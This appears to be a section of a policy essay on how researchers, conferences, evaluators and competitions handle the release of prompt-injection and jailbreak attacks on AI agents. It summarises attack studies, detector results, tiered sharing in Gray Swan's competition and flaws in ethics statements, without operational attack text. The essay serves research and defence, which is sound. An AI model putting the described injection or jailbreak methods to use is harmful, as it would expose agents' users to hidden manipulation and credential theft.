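Three of the five attack papers offer restricted material on request. In each case the researchers decide who gets it and publish few criteria. Wang and colleagues ask people to request permission and disclose their intended use, but do not say which uses they would refuse. Szczepaniak and colleagues promise their generator to "vetted researchers" for defensive work without describing the vetting. Owiredu-Ashley offers the full artifacts to researchers who want to replicate the results, and summaries of the two withheld goals to "verified AI safety researchers", but does not explain the verification.

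None of these papers sets a deadline for answering requests or provides an appeal. Requesters can also easily invent an intended use, and a researcher in another country can do little to check it. A stated purpose creates a record, which might discourage someone who wants to stay anonymous, but it would not stop someone determined to lie.

Evidence from biomedicine suggests that many honest requests would fail too. In 2022 Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak reported that they had requested data from 1,792 biomedical papers whose authors had all declared that they would share it. Only about 7% did. Medical researchers have to consider patients' privacy, so the figure may not apply to attack code. But requests also fail because authors ignore emails or have moved on, which happens in other fields as well.

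How much a restriction hinders replication depends on what is missing. Wang and colleagues print their algorithms step by step and report that making one planted review took less than four hours on a single specialised processor for most models. A competent team could rebuild the attack without their code. That helps replication, but it also means that restricting the code mainly delays people with less skill. They may be the right group to slow down, since skilled attackers could work out much of this themselves.

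Withholding the prompts weakened the jailbreak study more. Owiredu-Ashley held one conversation for each combination of goal and model, and acknowledges that the results cannot support general claims. With 4 successes in 15 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be from about 11% to 52%. Others can repeat the procedure with new prompts, but without the originals they cannot check the four successes behind the reported rate.

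Withholding an attack generator can also hurt defenders, who could use its output to train detectors. Szczepaniak and colleagues argue that existing detectors miss trigger-based injections because their training data contained none. In their tests, injections succeeded 34.3% of the time without a detector. Retraining two existing detectors on the generator's output cut this to about 8%, and the researchers' own detector cut it to 3.0%. Until the generator is available, other developers have to make such training data themselves. They can do this because the paper lists the kinds of parts the generator uses and how many of each, but each developer will have to repeat the same work.

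A better scheme would publish its criteria, name someone besides the authors who can decide, and promise an answer within a few weeks. It would also have to state how recipients must store the files and whether they may share them. It should not require a university post. Owiredu-Ashley and Soheil Khodayari, the first author of the web study, both describe themselves as independent researchers, so such a rule could have excluded them.

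Researchers can sometimes test other people's defences without releasing the attack. A developer could send them a defence, and they could run the test and return the scores with a few examples of failures. This takes up the researchers' time and would not suit someone who wants to understand why a defence failed, but it may be enough for a small company that only wants to know whether its mail assistant is vulnerable.

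### What conferences and review boards can refuse

Academic conferences have the most direct power over a paper. USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, expects authors to discuss the ethics of their work and to share their code and data unless they can justify withholding them. Its committee can reject a paper on ethical grounds even if a university board has approved the study. Other large security conferences can do the same, and reviewers at NeurIPS can refer a paper for a separate ethics review.

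These two expectations conflict for an attack paper, because sharing everything may cause harm while withholding everything makes the results impossible to check. Wu and colleagues, who follow the USENIX guidelines, leave the full-strength malicious code out of the public release but let reviewers inspect it through the conference's submission system. The reviewers can then confirm independently that the code exists and matches the paper. This access ends with the review, so later researchers cannot use it.

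A conference can act only on papers submitted to it, and often only after they are public. Szczepaniak and colleagues put their paper online themselves, as a preprint, while they were still notifying companies, so a later rejection could not have made it private again. Reviewers can also miss problems. A leading security conference accepted the University of Minnesota's paper on flawed Linux patches, which the researchers later withdrew because of complaints from the Linux maintainers.

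Conferences can impose severe penalties when their own interests are at stake. ICML's organisers rejected 497 papers because reviewers had broken the conference's rules on language models. A conference could use similar penalties against authors who misdescribe what they release or break an embargo, but it would first need someone to check for these violations.

University boards can refuse a study or stop one in progress, which gives them more power over the conduct of research than any conference has. They have much less influence over the publication of attacks. Their job is to protect the people a study involves, and four of the five attack papers state that they involved no human subjects or participants. The fifth, by Wang and colleagues, does not mention a board. So probably no board considered any of the five release plans.

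The main US regulation on human research tells institutional review boards not to count the long-range effects of applying a study's findings among its risks. A criminal's later use of published code is arguably one of those effects, so sending every attack paper to a board would not ensure that someone weighs that risk. The rule is worth keeping because it stops boards from suppressing research over its political consequences. A conference committee with security expertise can better judge a release, provided it sees the plan before the paper appears online.

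Owiredu-Ashley's project probably fell outside most of these controls, since it involved no human subjects for a university board to protect, and anyone can post a preprint without going through a conference. The companies whose models were attacked could have closed the project's accounts, but they are poor judges of research that embarrasses them.

### Standards for outside evaluators

Companies have more control over the organisations they invite to test unreleased models. Anthropic, for example, can enforce its rules for evaluators by withholding the model. An evaluator whose work depends on early access has a strong reason to comply.

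The same dependence can make an evaluator reluctant to publish bad news. Because the company can end the relationship, a careful evaluator may soften its findings even if nobody threatens it. Safety rules and publication rights should therefore be separate parts of the agreement. The company can reasonably insist on a closed network and a short embargo for attacks that still work. But it should agree before the test begins that the evaluator may publish the success rate and the kinds of failure, whatever they are.

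A standard written by one company also cannot bind an evaluator that buys ordinary access to a public model, and another company may demand different controls. Government institutes depend less on developers' goodwill, but they need checks too, as the UK institute's own incident showed. If the institutes published their reasons for decisions such as giving a test internet access, outsiders could judge whether they follow their own standards.

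### A competition that shared attacks in tiers

Gray Swan's prompt injection competition, run with the UK's AI Security Institute and several AI laboratories, handled attacks in a more organised way. Its 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer. To count as successful, an attack also had to stay hidden from the user.

Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and some strategies worked across several families of models. More capable models were only slightly more likely to resist. Volunteers could attack as much as they liked, so these rates show how often determined attackers succeeded and don't measure the risk from an average email.

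Dziemian and colleagues report that the competition's organisers gave each laboratory the successful attacks on its own models and gave the British and American government institutes the full set. The organisers publicly released the competition environment and 95 attacks that had worked against a Qwen model but against none of the closed commercial models.

This policy gives the most dangerous material to the people who can use it to fix weaknesses, and researchers don't have to ask a busy author for a favour. A company can train on attacks against its own model without learning how to attack a rival's. The government institutes can look for weaknesses that several companies share. Anyone else can use the public environment but has to write their own attacks.

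The 95 public attacks can still do harm. Many people run Qwen models, which are free to download, and no company monitors their agents. Hofer and colleagues found that attacks optimised on a small Qwen model succeeded about 22% to 36% of the time on larger Qwen models. They had selected cases in which the original attack worked, and their attacks were machine-optimised strings, unlike much of what people write by hand. The result still suggests that the organisers protected users of commercial models better than users of Qwen.

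Small companies are also at a disadvantage. A start-up that builds a mail assistant on a commercial model is responsible for the assistant's tools but cannot obtain the private attacks on that model. The laboratories could run them against such products on request and report the results.

### Private test sets

Keeping successful attacks private also helps keep a benchmark accurate. Once a test is public, a developer may train a model on it, either deliberately or because the test's text is among the web pages collected for training. The model's score then improves more than its resistance to new attacks does.

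Wang and colleagues, for example, attacked a version of Llama 3 that other researchers had trained to resist prompt injection, and succeeded 63.8% of the time. They then trained it further on 5,000 samples, half of which contained injections made with their method. The success rate fell to 53.3% for new attacks made in the same way but was 81.0% for attacks made with a slightly different configuration. They give no earlier figure for that configuration, so it is unclear whether the training made the model worse. But a developer who tested only with the familiar kind of attack would have reported a much lower risk than an attacker would find.

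A private test set can reveal this gap only if its attacks differ in kind from the public ones. Testers can measure how much that difference matters. Szczepaniak and colleagues divided the parts of their injections into two groups, trained their detector on attacks built from one group and tested it on attacks built from the other. It caught 88.0% of these attacks, with false alarms on 4.7% of ordinary documents. In a separate test without this division, it caught every attack, with a similar rate of false alarms. The harder test covered only new wording, because the attackers' goals were the same in both groups.

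Private attacks become less secret with use, because testing a commercial model means sending them to the company's servers, where the company could keep them. A contract can forbid training on that traffic, but outsiders would struggle to detect a breach. The organisers therefore need to replace the attacks regularly, as Gray Swan intends to do through further competitions. But new attacks make scores from different dates hard to compare, as happened with Claude Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark.

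Outsiders also cannot find mistakes in a test they cannot see, and scoring mistakes can be large. Hofer and colleagues compared a language model's judgments of whether attacks succeeded with AgentDojo's exact checks. The model never missed a real success, but many of the successes it reported were false, and against GPT-5 only 29.4% were real. They used the model to guide their search and relied on exact checks for the final results. A private benchmark that relied on such a model for scoring could report more than three times as many successful attacks as there were.

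Organisers can reduce this problem by publishing the environment, the scoring program and some retired attacks with their results, and keeping only the live attacks private. Outsiders can then test the scoring on their own examples. An auditor with no stake in the ranking should also see a random sample of the private attacks and the logs of what each model did.

### Are ethics statements boilerplate?

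Critics complain that ethics statements are boilerplate that authors add to satisfy a conference after making all the important decisions. Conferences have struggled with this too. In 2020 NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of broader impact, and the following year it replaced the statement with a checklist.

One way to test the complaint is to compare what a statement promises with the rest of the paper. Among the five attack papers, this turns up several discrepancies:

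- Wang and colleagues promise restricted access to their code and data, but their abstract describes both as available at a public web address.
- Owiredu-Ashley withholds the attack prompts but lists the conversation logs as released, and describes a log format that includes each prompt. The logs would need editing before release.
- Szczepaniak and colleagues commit to coordinated disclosure, but published success rates for nine named products before they had finished notifying the companies.
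- Wu and colleagues withhold the full-strength malicious code, but their paper prints one planted tool in full, including code that collects credentials.

Some of these discrepancies may have innocent explanations. A web address can lead to instructions for requesting access, and an attacker cannot learn from a success rate how to achieve it. Wu and colleagues never claimed to withhold the whole attack. Five papers are too few to estimate how common such discrepancies are, but they suggest that nobody closely compared the statements with the releases.

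These discrepancies also weaken the harshest version of the complaint, because readers can catch them only because the statements include specific promises about files, companies and dates. Wu and colleagues describe how they disarmed their malicious code in enough detail for another laboratory to copy the method. Wang and colleagues list the companies they notified, and those companies could confirm or deny it.

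The papers are weakest where they weigh the benefits of publication against the harms. Szczepaniak and colleagues, Wang and colleagues and Hofer and colleagues all conclude, in nearly interchangeable sentences, that publication does more good than harm. None of them estimates either side or describes a result that would have led them to publish less.

Without asking for longer statements, conferences could require authors to list each file, who may have it, who decides on access, and which companies received a report and when. A reviewer could check the list in a few minutes by opening the links. Judging whether a particular release is worth its risk is harder and would still require an argument. Reviewers could ask authors to give the strongest reason against their own choice.
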